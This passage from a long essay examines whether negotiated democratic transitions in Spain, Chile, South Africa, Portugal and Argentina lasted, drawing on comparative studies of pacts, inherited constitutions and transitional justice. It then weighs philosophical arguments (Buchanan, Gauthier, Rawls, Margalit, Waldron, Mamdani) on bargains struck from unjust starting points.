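Spain, Chile and South Africa have all stayed democratic, but three successes cannot show that the concessions were the reason. Political scientists have therefore compared dozens of transitions at a time. Most find that negotiated transitions turn out well, but it is much harder to tell whether the bargain itself helped or whether bargains happen mainly where democracy already had good prospects.

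### Whether negotiated democracies last longer

Terry Lynn Karl made an influential case for pacts in *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990). She found no stable democracy in the region that had begun with ordinary people taking control from the traditional ruling classes, even briefly. The lasting democracies had come from transitions that elites controlled. Karl also warned that pacts could freeze a democracy in its early form. In the late 1950s, party leaders in Venezuela and Colombia made agreements that divided power between their parties and excluded newcomers and major reforms. Venezuela's system lasted four decades, until voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had campaigned against it and went on to weaken democracy.

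In *Democratic Transitions*, Guo and Stradiotto compared countries around the world from the start of the twentieth century and found that democracies lasted longer when the opposition and the old elite had worked together on the transition. Countries that left communism fit this pattern less well. Democrats in Estonia and Lithuania were strong enough to set most of the terms themselves, and both countries became stable democracies. In Russia, the president and the parliament were more evenly matched but could not agree on a constitution, and in October 1993 Boris Yeltsin had tanks fire on the parliament building.

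Studies of completed pacts also leave out failed negotiations. Iakovlev (2022), in *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, tried to correct this by collecting every attempt since 1974 in which a government in crisis held at least one round of talks with its opponents about democracy. He found 45. In 29, the two sides reached a pact and the country became more democratic. In seven, they reached a pact but democracy did not follow. In the other nine, the talks collapsed, and none of those countries fully democratised afterwards.

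Of the 36 completed pacts, 29 succeeded (81 percent). The success rate falls to 64 percent (29 out of 45) when failed talks are included. The lower figure is the relevant one for an opposition leader deciding whether to negotiate, because nobody knows beforehand whether talks will produce a pact.

Even 64 percent may overstate the success rate. Iakovlev counted a country as a full success if its score on a 0-to-1 democracy index rose by at least 0.15 within three years. Tunisia passed that test after 2011, but its president suspended parliament in 2021 and has since jailed many of his opponents. Mali passed it after 1991, but its army took power in 2012 and again in 2020. Chile, a borderline case of a pact, is not among the 45.

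Even a better list of cases would not remove another difficulty, which is that pacts may be easier to reach where democracy was already likely, for instance because the country has strong trade unions. Suppose that 100 countries have a strong opposition and another 100 have a weak one. Whether or not anyone signs a pact, 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second become democracies. Pacts are reached in 80 of the countries with a strong opposition and in 20 of those with a weak one.

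| | Democracies among countries with a pact | Democracies among countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opposition | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Weak opposition | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| **All countries** | **70 of 100** | **40 of 100** |

In this example, pacts appear to raise the chance of democracy by 30 percentage points but actually have no effect. A researcher could discover this by comparing strong oppositions only with other strong oppositions, but the strength of an opposition under a dictatorship is hard to measure. Iakovlev found that when a trade union took part in the talks, democracy followed in every case except Sudan's in 1985. He suspects that strong organisations, rather than the bargaining, may explain much of the success that earlier scholars credited to pacts. The statistics show that a democracy that began with a deal can survive, but they are much weaker evidence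 that the deal caused its survival.

### Constitutions that the old rulers left behind

The political scientist Barbara Geddes doubted that pacts explain much, because nobody can enforce them once the old rulers have gone. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) replied that a constitution can enforce a pact if the old rulers write it before they leave and make it hard to change. They found that dictators whose constitutions outlasted their rule were less likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed.

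In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo count 33 of 111 leaders as punished, excluding caretakers who served for less than a year. Their measure covers only the first year out of office, so Pinochet counts as unpunished because his arrest in London came much later.

The book also examines whether such constitutions protect the wealth of the old elite. It compares "elite-biased" democracies, which began under a constitution from the outgoing regime, with "popular" democracies, which wrote their own or revived one from an earlier democratic period. The data cover up to 151 countries, from 1950 to 2006 for total government spending and from the 1970s for the other measures. The analysis controls for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, for shocks that hit every country in the same year, and for income, population and several other factors.

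| Measure, as a share of GDP | Elite-biased compared with popular democracies | Usual variation within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 1.78 points lower | 4.03 points |
| Social spending | 0.51 points lower | 1.62 points |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | 0.58 points lower | 2.48 points |

The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far a country's figure typically is from its own average. The gap in total spending is a little under half a standard deviation, and the gap in taxes is about a quarter. In an economy worth 100 billion dollars a year, an elite-biased democracy would spend about 510 million dollars less a year on social programmes, a modest sum that becomes large over a generation.

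These gaps remained when Albertus and Menaldo controlled for the kind of dictatorship that came before, such as military or one-party rule. Elite-biased democracies at first seemed to have smaller governments than the dictatorships they replaced, but after the same adjustment they seemed to have larger ones. So there is fair evidence that an inherited constitution goes with less redistribution than a new one, but little evidence that the poor do worse under it than they did under the dictator.

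The constitution may not be the cause, however, because elites that can dictate one can often resist taxes in other ways too, for example by threatening to move their money abroad. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) had found, in data for 1972–2008, that democracy brought more redistribution only where elites were politically weak at the time of the transition, as when they faced a revolution. Albertus and Menaldo tried to isolate the constitution's effect with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on outside influences on the constitution that would not otherwise affect redistribution. Such influences are hard to find, and readers have to judge whether the chosen ones qualify.

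Researchers' estimates of the size of the problem also differ. On the politics site Good Authority, Albertus and Menaldo reported that 71 percent of new democracies since 1800 had inherited a constitution designed under dictatorship. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, combined the same list of constitutions with a different list of transitions and found inherited constitutions in 37 of 77 transitions between 1946 and 2004, or 48 percent.

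Chile fits the category well, but South Africa, which Albertus and Menaldo also include, does not. They say the National Party had basically a veto over the country's institutions, but its cabinet seats gave it no veto, and an elected assembly with a large ANC majority wrote the 1996 constitution. If South Africa has redistributed less than its poorer citizens hoped, an inherited constitution is unlikely to be the reason.

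### Trials, amnesties and truth commissions

Researchers have disagreed most about whether punishing the old regime's agents makes later abuses less likely. Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009) studied 91 transitions between 1970 and 2004 in *Does Transitional Justice Work?* They measured human rights on a five-level scale of political terror, and democracy by Freedom House ratings. Neither trials nor amnesties alone made a detectable difference, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse results. Countries improved when they combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission.

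That seems odd, since an amnesty is meant to prevent trials. *The Justice Balance* (2010) argues that an amnesty can keep the old regime's supporters quiet while the new democracy is weak, and that trials can begin once it is secure. Chile followed this order, although nobody in 1990 had planned it.

In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Kim and Sikkink (2010) concluded from data on 100 countries that prosecutions reduce repression. They measured repression on a scale from 0 to 8 that combines torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. In a 2009 draft, Sikkink and Kim estimated that a country's score fell by 0.16 points in the year it began prosecuting and by about 0.32 within five years. For a country with twenty years of prosecutions, they estimated an eventual drop of 0.78. For comparison, moving from the harshest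 autocracy to the fullest democracy lowered the score by 1.12.

The effect grows because repression in one year partly carries over into the next. If *b* is the immediate effect and *a* the share that carries over, then:

long-run effect = *b* / (1 − *a*)

The draft's figures imply that *a* is about 0.56, so an immediate drop of 0.34 eventually becomes 0.34/0.44, or roughly 0.78. By the same calculation, a truth commission lowered the score by 0.19 at first and 0.43 in the end, which contradicts Olsen and colleagues' finding that truth commissions do harm when used alone.

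The draft also reported that a country with no trials of its own saw a similar improvement if at least four of its neighbours held them. This finding is relevant to the worry that trials like Pinochet's harm people in other countries, but the sample contains only countries that had a transition. If fear of prosecution persuades a dictator to stay in power, the sample excludes his country, and the results don't reflect the harm to his victims.

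According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the two teams worked together because their results conflicted. Their study, *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), covered 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. It counted the trials, guilty verdicts and amnesties in each country, while earlier work had mostly recorded only whether there were any.

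Ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points on the 0-to-8 scale of protection from state violence, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. A civil war lowered the score by about 1.4. Amnesties made no clear difference to violence, but each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points on a similar scale of civil and political rights, such as free speech and free elections. Contrary to the justice-balance theory, trials and amnesties did not reinforce each other. Killings of civilians did not rise in the year after trials began, despite the fears of critics of prosecution.

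One drawback of counting amnesties this way is that Spain's single sweeping law counts as one, while Dancy and colleagues count eight in Argentina between 1983 and 1990. A high number may reflect years of argument over who should go free, and a country where people can argue about that in public probably has better civil rights regardless of its amnesties.

The team's later results no longer show a benefit from amnesties. Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice* presents findings from an expanded database that runs to 2020. Prosecutions, truth commissions and payments to victims are all associated with less repression in new or struggling democracies, but amnesties improve neither human rights nor political participation. Among 99 countries that had been through civil war, ten trials were associated with a roughly 25 percent lower probability of renewed fighting after ten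 years of peace.

| Study | Trials | Amnesties | Truth commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | Help only with amnesties | Help only with trials | Harm if used alone |
| Kim and Sikkink | Less repression | Not tested | Less repression |
| Dancy and colleagues | Less repression | More civil and political rights | Not tested |
| Open Global Rights | Less repression, more polarisation | No improvement | Less repression |

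Three of the four analyses favour trials, but countries do not choose trials at random. Skaar (1999), in *Truth commissions, trials – or nothing?*, looked at about 30 countries, mainly in Latin America and Africa, and found that governments were more likely to hold trials when the outgoing regime was weaker. A weak outgoing regime also leaves fewer people in the police and army who can torture, so abuses might have fallen even without trials.

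Dancy and colleagues tried to address this by comparing countries with similar human rights records, courts, neighbours and types of transition. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter several times as much as the measured ones to cancel the effect of prosecutions, so the link is unlikely to be purely accidental. But this does not show what would happen if a government facing an undefeated army put its commander on trial next month.

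The newest research examines whether democracies last. *Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline* (Dancy and Thoms, 2025) notes that more than half of the democracies that emerged from autocracy or civil war in the past fifty years have since weakened or collapsed, and asks whether dealing with past crimes is partly to blame. On Open Global Rights, the team reports that new democracies that did a great deal about past abuses were far less likely to return to autocracy, but that prosecutions were associated with more political polarisation and more restrictions on civil society groups.

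*Is the global decline of democracy a failure of transitional justice?* (TJET, 2025) warns that such answers are not final. The database described in *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which kinds of countries to compare, so they can check how much a result depends on the sample.

### How citizens judge the bargain

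About three-quarters of Spaniards in 1985, and 86 percent in 2000, told the state's Centre for Sociological Research that they were proud of their transition. The question was about how the country had become democratic and did not mention the amnesty or the unopened graves. In October 2025, almost fifty years after Franco's death, the same centre found that about 21 percent of Spaniards considered the years of his dictatorship good or very good for the country, while around two-thirds considered them bad or very bad.

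Chileans have become more divided about the coup. In polls by the firm CERC-Mori, the share who thought the armed forces had been right to overthrow Allende rose from 16 percent in 2013 to 36 percent in 2023. The rise suggests that trials and two truth commissions did not settle the argument about the past. It does not mean that Chileans approve of what the Concertación conceded in 1989, and by 2023 many respondents were too young to remember the dictatorship.

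In 2000 and 2001 the political scientist James Gibson and his team interviewed more than 3,700 South Africans and told each of them a story about a man who received amnesty for a political killing. In some versions, assigned at random, the victim's family received compensation, a chance to speak in public or a sincere apology. Most people thought the amnesty unfair to the family, but less unfair when the family got something in return. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between countries, though the study measures reactions to a story and not to a real killer's release. In practice the government paid victims much less than the truth commission had recommended, so many real cases were closer to the versions in which the family received no compensation.

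More recent polls show deep disappointment with what followed. In 2021 about two-thirds of South Africans told Afrobarometer, an African survey network, that they would give up elections for an unelected government that could provide security, jobs and housing. In most rounds of a long-running survey by the Institute for Justice and Reconciliation in Cape Town, people named the gap between rich and poor as the country's main division. Both results may reflect unemployment, crime and corruption as much as the terms negotiated in 1993. Neither survey included a question about whether people would have preferred to risk a war.

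### Portugal and Argentina

Nobody can rerun South Africa's transition without the property clause. The nearest substitutes are countries whose old rulers got less protection.

On 25 April 1974, young Portuguese officers who were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted almost half a century. Over the next nineteen months, the authorities and workers' committees removed or suspended about 20,000 people from their jobs. The government nationalised the banks and much of heavy industry, and farm workers occupied more than a million hectares of large estates in the south. In November 1975, moderate officers defeated a revolt by the far left. The constitution of 1976 declared the nationalisations irreversible and gave a council of officers a veto over laws, which it kept until 1982.

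A new democracy can survive an attack on property and a purge of officials, as Portugal's did after its revolution. Portugal has remained a democracy, and far fewer people died in its transition than in Spain's. The sociologist Robert Fishman argues in *Democratic Practice* (2019) that the revolution made Portuguese politicians more willing than Spanish ones to listen to protesters and the poor.

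But much of this was temporary. From 1977, governments returned a large part of the land, many purged officials got their jobs back, and a 1989 amendment allowed the state to sell the companies it had seized. It is hard to know whether democracy would have been as secure if the owners had lost everything for good. Portugal's revolutionaries also had the advantage of coming from the army. Spain's opposition had no troops, and most Spanish officers had made their careers under Franco.

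In Argentina, the army had lost the Falklands War and much of its authority before it gave up power in 1983. The generals granted themselves an amnesty before leaving office, and the new Congress annulled it within days of taking office. In 1985 a civilian court tried nine former junta members, convicted five and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

The trials met resistance when the cases reached officers who were still serving. A law of December 1986 gave prosecutors sixty days to bring any further charges, which Dancy and colleagues note unintentionally increased the number of claims. In April 1987 officers occupied an army base near Buenos Aires and demanded an end to the trials. Congress soon passed a law that excused lower-ranking men on the grounds that they had followed orders. There were three more revolts, the last of which loyal troops crushed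 in December 1990. President Carlos Menem pardoned many officers in 1989 and the convicted commanders at the end of 1990.

Scholars classify Argentina differently. Albertus and Menaldo cite it as a democracy that started without a dictator's constitution, while Iakovlev lists it as a successful pact. Both descriptions have some basis, because the generals could not dictate terms in 1983 but later used force to obtain many of the terms they wanted.

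Argentina's trials of 1985 show that a new democracy can convict its former rulers and survive, at least when those rulers have just lost a war. The revolts show that even a defeated army may use force to resist prosecutions, though the rebels demanded an end to the trials and did not try to take over the government. Chile's army in 1990 was undefeated and still under Pinochet's command, so we cannot infer from Argentina whether Aylwin could safely have put him on trial.

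Argentina's concessions did not last either. Congress annulled the two amnesty laws in 2003 and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005, so the protection that officers won for their colleagues by rebelling in 1987 lasted less than twenty years. By 2008, according to figures Sikkink cites, more than 212 human rights cases were in progress and 330 of the accused were detained awaiting trial.

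## Moral arguments for and against a deal made from an unjust starting point

A family may be right to pay a ransom, but the kidnapper still has no right to the money. The same may be true of a negotiated transition. Even if the concessions in Spain, Chile and South Africa prevented war, that does not prove that the people who benefited had a right to what they kept.

Defenders of such bargains sometimes conflate a practical claim with a moral one. The practical claim is that talks must begin from the existing distribution of power and property, because the people who hold it can refuse to sign. The moral claim is that this distribution is also a fair baseline, so anyone who later takes something from its holders wrongs them. Those holders would include the white buyer of the farm discussed earlier, which the South African state took from a black family in 1960.

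| Reason for leaving the farm with its present owner | What the reason supports |
|---|---|
| Taking it might start a war | Leaving it alone while the danger lasts |
| The owner's party will not sign otherwise | Offering it in the negotiations |
| Food production might fall | Keeping a competent farmer on the land |
| He paid full price and knew nothing of the eviction | Some right to the farm or to compensation |
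| He built a dam because the new constitution promised him security | Some right to the value of the dam |

A settlement might leave a farm with its current owner to avoid war, get the deal signed and protect the food supply. These reasons would be equally good if the owner were the official who evicted the previous occupants. They justify starting from the present distribution of property only while those circumstances last, and they don't give the owner a right to the farm. A right has to come from something about the owner himself, such as the price he paid or the work he did because he trusted a promise.

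If the status quo were a moral baseline, a regime could also improve its position by transferring property just before signing a deal. Hamber describes how de Klerk's government, as majority rule approached, privatised many state companies and handed 96 percent of white state schools to local communities.

### Buchanan: starting from here

James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1986, made the best-known case for starting from the status quo. "We start from here, from where we are", he wrote in the preface to *The Limits of Liberty* (1975).

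In the book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagined two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, stealing the other's and guarding his own, until neither can do better by changing how he spends his time. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution, and it may be very unequal. Both people would gain by stealing and guarding less, so they agree to disarm, and property rights can then develop. If one is much stronger, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weaker person working for the stronger and keeping a little more than he could have secured in the fighting. Buchanan admitted that this was a somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery, and he did not approve of the institution. According to Econlib, it follows that people who are better at predation than at production might have to be bought off.

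In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan argued that reform has to begin with existing arrangements because no others exist, but he denied that he was defending them. He asked those who wanted to impose a fairer distribution who would impose it, and what would give that person or institution the right. He proposed changing basic rights only by agreement. As the economist Peter Boettke observes in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), a reformer who accepts this must be ready to compensate the losers.

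Buchanan thought that privileged people would sometimes agree to accept less. In his example, A would get 10 units in a lawless struggle and B would get 2. By disarming, each gains 5, so they settle on 15 and 7. Years later A comes to believe that a new struggle would leave them with 6 each. If they then disarmed again on the same terms, each would have 11. A may therefore offer to move to 13 and 9 now, giving up 2 units to avoid a possible loss of 4. De Klerk's decision to negotiate in 1990, while his army was still strong, fits this reasoning well.

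Buchanan also saw that it could fail, because people who control the government may think themselves safe and refuse to give up anything. He expected such a refusal to invite disorder or revolution.

Buchanan's question about who would impose a change is serious, because a government that can take land from the undeserving without their consent may later take it from anyone. The Chilean junta also believed that it was correcting an unjust distribution. But his argument supports only the practical claim, and he went further, writing that the status quo, whatever its history, "must be evaluated as if it were legitimate contractually". He accepted that the status quo might fail that evaluation, but he still wanted any change to come by agreement, which would give the people who gained from an injustice a veto over its repair.

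Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, shows that under Buchanan's rule, abolition requires the consent of slave owners if they count as holders of rights. Britain bought that consent in 1833 for 20 million pounds, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and may have avoided a war like the American one. The enslaved people received nothing. One can defend the payment as a way to end slavery sooner without thinking that the owners deserved it. But if the owners had refused every offer, slavery would have continued under Buchanan's rule. Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, so that an arrangement counts as an agreement only if people are free to leave it.

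### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier shared Buchanan's ambition to derive rules from bargains among self-interested people, but he thought the bargaining had to begin from a different starting point. In chapter 7 of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tells a parable about masters who rule slaves by force. Force is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so they strike a bargain that seems to benefit everyone, in which the masters give up coercion and the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, and the bargain collapses.

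Suppose a slave's labour on his master's land produces 100 a year. The master gives him 20, spends 30 on overseers and keeps 50. If they agree to dismiss the overseers and split the 30 saved equally, the worker gets 35 and the master gets 65.

| Situation | Worker | Master | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Bargain that starts from slavery | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Each works alone, without coercion | 80 | 10 | 0 |
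| Bargain that starts from working alone | 85 | 15 | 0 |

The worker accepted 35 because the overseers kept his alternative down to 20. Without them he can earn 80 alone, so he leaves. A voluntary arrangement could still benefit both men, because together they produce 100 and separately only 90. It would have to start from the 80 and 10 they can earn separately, and splitting the extra 10 equally would give the worker 85 and the other man 15.

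A regime that disarms faces a similar danger because its opponents become strong enough to demand more, as the earlier bargaining numbers showed. Gauthier also argued that the former slaves are not breaking faith when they walk away from the deal, because rational people are bound only by agreements that began from an acceptable position.

He defined that position with a rule he adapted from John Locke and called the proviso. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints*, the rule forbids anyone to improve his own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's. I have worsened your situation if you would have fared better in my absence. People enter the bargain with their own abilities, the fruits of their labour and whatever they acquired without taking advantage of others. Anyone who breaks the rule owes full compensation for the harm. The proviso does not require equality, so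 a talented person may still start with much more than an untalented one.

Gauthier also argued that refusing unfair terms is in a person's interest. As Koons (1994) explains, someone known to accept any deal that leaves him slightly better off will keep getting poor offers, while someone who insists on a fair share does not invite them. The ANC took a somewhat similar stand when it refused de Klerk a permanent veto. Koons notes Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that whether insisting is rational depends on what one expects others to do. Spain's deputies in 1977, for example, could not be confident that the army would respond to a refusal with a better offer.

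In a 1988 reply to Gauthier, which Meadowcroft quotes, Buchanan argued that to call an agreement coercive, one must compare it with something the weaker party could really have had. A slave whose master will always be there to recapture him has no independent life to return to, so the 80 in the example is not a real alternative.

The British abolition law provides a rough historical test. It required freed field workers to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" for up to six years, without pay for most of the week, and magistrates could order floggings for those who refused. Colonial legislatures ended the scheme two years early, in 1838. Many people then left the plantations in Jamaica, where spare land was available, but most in Barbados had to stay and work for wages because planters owned nearly all the land. Buchanan was right that what people can do depends on what is available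 to them. But the planters themselves had made the land in Barbados unavailable, and Gauthier objects to anyone gaining a bargaining advantage in that way.

The proviso has its own problems. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, imagine a district with two slave owners, one cruel and the other even crueller. If the less cruel owner did not exist, the other would own all the slaves. The less cruel owner's slaves are therefore better off than they would be without him, so by Gauthier's test he has not worsened their situation. Defenders of apartheid made a similar comparison when they pointed out that black South Africans earned more than people in neighbouring countries. A better test would compare people's situation with how they would have fared if nobody had wronged them, but applying it requires already knowing what counts as a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy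 describes this as a general difficulty for theories like Gauthier's. If bargainers need moral rules before they start, it is unclear how much of morality the bargain explains.

South Africa's property clause is a good test of the parable, because after coercion ended, white owners kept much of what they had gained from it. Gauthier's reasoning suggests that the majority would drop the clause as soon as it could. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC held more than two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly and led all nine provincial governments, enough to amend the constitution, but it did not change the clause.

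One reason the bargain held is that the owners still had something to offer. The slaves in the parable get nothing from continuing to serve, whereas the ANC expected secure property to bring investment, jobs and taxes. The 1996 clause also changed the terms by giving evicted families claims of their own, which moved the deal some way towards the starting point Gauthier wanted. Finally, the losses fell mostly on people other than those who kept the bargain. A landless family that reoccupied its old farm would still have faced police sent by a government it had probably voted for. The parable explains why many South Africans feel no obligation to respect the old distribution, but it does not reliably predict what their leaders will do.

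### Rawls and Margalit on compromise

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected the idea that bargaining strength could determine what is just, remarking that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He nevertheless thought that a balance of power could lead to something better.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls used the term *modus vivendi* for a settlement that each side keeps only because it lacks the strength to do better. His example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when either would have suppressed the other if it had become dominant. A settlement is more than a modus vivendi if the parties would still keep its terms after a shift in power. Rawls hoped that people who lived under a modus vivendi for long enough might come to value its rules for their own sake and keep them even when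 they could profit from breaking them.

By Rawls's test, different parts of the same pact can have different standing. Chile's right defended the appointed senators until those seats began to favour its opponents, which is how people treat a modus vivendi. Free elections have fared better. When the ANC lost its majority in South Africa's 2024 election, it accepted the result and formed a coalition. People who rely on an unjust concession have little assurance under this test, because if others granted it only out of fear, they lose their reason to honour it once they are no longer afraid.

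The philosopher Bernard Williams put more weight on order. He called securing order and safety the "first" political question because a society has to answer it before it can answer any other. This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses a settlement as a mere truce. Thousands of South Africans died during the negotiations, and an earlier truce could have saved many of them. But Williams did not think that order alone made a government legitimate, and his point supports accepting a concession more clearly than it supports keeping it forever.

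In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argued that people may give up a good deal of justice for peace, but may never make a "rotten" compromise, which he defined as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime of cruelty and humiliation.

By Margalit's standard, a person could sign South Africa's 1993 constitution, however unjust some of its terms were, but not its 1983 constitution. The 1983 constitution created separate chambers of parliament for people whom the state classified as Coloured and Indian, and none for the black majority. Politicians who accepted it in return for seats were helping to maintain apartheid. The 1993 agreements protected the owners of land that the state had taken by force, but they ended racial rule.

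Critics can object that Margalit's absolute ban may lead to more deaths. If a rebel army will stop a massacre only in return for control of a province that it will rule cruelly, refusing means letting the massacre continue. Even Margalit had to compare evils in the hardest case. He defended the alliance with Stalin against Hitler on the ground that Nazism attacked the very idea of a shared humanity. His rule is easier to apply to the three transitions, because in each of them the regime whose crimes were at issue was leaving power.

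### Whether leaders may waive a victim's claim

In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), Archbishop Desmond Tutu answered the complaint that South Africa's politicians had given away something that belonged to the victims. He pointed out that many of the negotiators had themselves suffered prison, torture or exile, and that people who had lived under apartheid then elected them by a large majority. He also argued that amnesty was compatible with justice. Criminal courts focus on punishing the offender, he wrote, while restorative justice tries to repair the relationships that the crime damaged. He added that a policeman who confesses to murder in front of his family and neighbours also suffers for it.

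In *The Moral Foundations of Truth Commissions* (2000), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that a commission which gives up trials sacrifices something of moral importance and must justify the loss by more than stability. The justification has to appeal to a moral good, offer reasons that people of very different outlooks can accept, and be reflected in the commission's own work. Forgiveness does not meet this standard, because a victim's widow may reasonably refuse to forgive, and a democracy should not expect all its citizens to share one view of reconciliation. They preferred to defend truth commissions as places where people can argue about the past in public and continue to disagree.

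Tutu's defenders can correctly reply that the law never required anyone to forgive, which limits the criticism to the reasons Tutu gave. His point about elections also has some force, since parliaments decide many other things for people who voted against them. It is a weaker answer to the families who lost their cases, because voters who had never lost a relative to the security police gave up much less by supporting the same policy.

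A leader's authority also depends on what he is giving up. Prosecutors in democracies drop cases without the victim's consent because a crime is an offence against the public as well as against a person, so parliament has a good claim to decide about punishment. But the right to sue for damages belongs to the victim's family. A state that cancels that right takes something of value, as when it takes a field to build a road, and it owes the family payment. The AZAPO judgment allowed the state to cancel such claims, but that does not settle how much it should pay.

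Suppose a court would award a family 500,000 rand if it could prove who killed a relative, but officials destroyed the records and left the family a 5 percent chance of success. The claim is then worth 25,000 rand on average, which makes the 30,000 rand that South Africa paid each victim seem generous. With the records intact, the chance might have been 50 percent and the claim worth 250,000 rand. A government that judges its payment against the lower figure lets the old state benefit from its own cover-up, which is the gain from wrongdoing that Gauthier wanted to keep out of the bargain.

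Leaders cannot forgive on behalf of victims. The historian Timothy Garton Ash reported the testimony of a woman whose husband had been abducted and killed. She told the truth commission that no government or commission could forgive, and that only she could.

### Promises made under threat

Most of the concessions came from people who feared what armed opponents would do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether promises made out of fear are binding. Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English civil wars, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that they are. He held that a prisoner who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, and that a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. John Locke argued the opposite in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that a robber who forces someone at knifepoint to sign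 over an estate gains no title to it, and neither does an unjust conqueror.

Locke's view is closer to what most people believe about robbers, but Hobbes's has an advantage for the robber's victims. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go, but fears that the prisoner will identify him to the police. The prisoner gladly promises silence. If everyone knows that such promises aren't binding, the kidnapper cannot safely release him, so the prisoner would be better off if he could bind himself to his promise.

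A policy of honouring extorted promises also makes kidnapping more attractive, so the prisoner's interest conflicts with that of future victims. Amnesties raise a similar conflict, because they can end a present danger or encourage future ones. An amnesty that persuades a junta to leave removes the threat for good, while one that officers can obtain again by staging another revolt encourages more revolts.

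There can be good reasons to keep an extorted promise even if the person who extorted it has no right to have it kept. Others may have relied on it, such as a young conscript who put down his rifle because of an amnesty whose terms he did not write, or civilians on both sides who depend on the peace that followed. These reasons are strongest soon after the deal, when breaking it could restart the fighting. They also protect the conscript more than the general who made the threat, since the general cannot complain that it did not get him everything he wanted.

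### Whether the promise binds the next generation

Buchanan conceded that inherited terms have little moral hold on people who never agreed to them. A person who gives his word feels honour-bound to keep it, but his children may not feel bound by it. In his illustration, violations rise from 0.001 percent of all behaviour to 0.01 percent from one generation to the next, with no change in policing. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. He expected heirs to comply more readily if their position was about as good as they could hope to get from a new bargain. This gives Chile's and South Africa's wealthy families a prudential reason to accept reform, but it does not establish what justice requires.

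Thomas Jefferson proposed a firmer limit in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to calculate that laws and public debts should expire after 19 years. Under his rule, Spain's amnesty would have expired in 1996 and South Africa's property clause in 2015, unless a new generation had renewed them.

Madison's reply is still one of the best defences of inherited terms. He wrote that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that those who enjoy the improvements can fairly bear some of the burdens. If every law lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rights. His argument applies well to ordinary titles and contracts, which millions of people rely on to plan their lives, but less well to a general's seat in the Senate,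 which could expire without disrupting anyone else's affairs.

Victims' claims also pass to a new generation. Locke thought the descendants of a conquered people kept a right to their ancestors' possessions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can weaken such a right. Suppose several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole, and one group seizes another's. Later every waterhole dries up except the stolen one. Waldron thought justice might then require everyone to share it, including the thieves, even though the seizure was wrong.

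Much of South Africa's land now supports towns, farm workers and buyers who had no part in the evictions, so Waldron's argument has some force there. One objection is that the argument rewards delay, since a victim's claim may weaken if the thief keeps what he stole for long enough. Waldron's example partly answers this, because the claim changes with people's needs and not just with the passage of time. A landowner with several unused farms could not appeal to scarcity to keep them all, and no owner could use the argument against people who need the land now, whether or not their grandparents lived on it.

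### Mamdani's survivors

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political theorist, thinks a settlement should not begin by dividing people into victims and perpetrators. The Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which human rights lawyers often treat as a model, followed a complete military victory, and neither side in South Africa could win one. The leaders a court would have tried were the people who had to stop the fighting. Black and white South Africans would also have to go on living in the same country.

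Mamdani argues that political violence differs from ordinary crime because political killers have supporters united by an issue, so imprisoning the killers leaves the cause of the violence in place. He therefore puts political reform first and calls the result "survivors' justice", counting as survivors everyone who lived through the conflict, including perpetrators and beneficiaries. He credits the talks that began at CODESA with achieving this kind of justice, because they turned enemies into political opponents under rules that included both.

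The idea's weakness is that it puts Steve Biko's widow in the same category as the policemen in whose custody he died. Mamdani answers that victims and perpetrators often change places during a civil war. This describes the fighting between ANC and Inkatha supporters in Natal much better than it describes a death in police custody. His other examples are also mixed. He praises the settlements that brought rebels into politics in Mozambique and rival groups into government in Uganda. But Mozambique's former rebels took up arms again in 2013, and Uganda's Yoweri Museveni was still president forty years after he took power in 1986.

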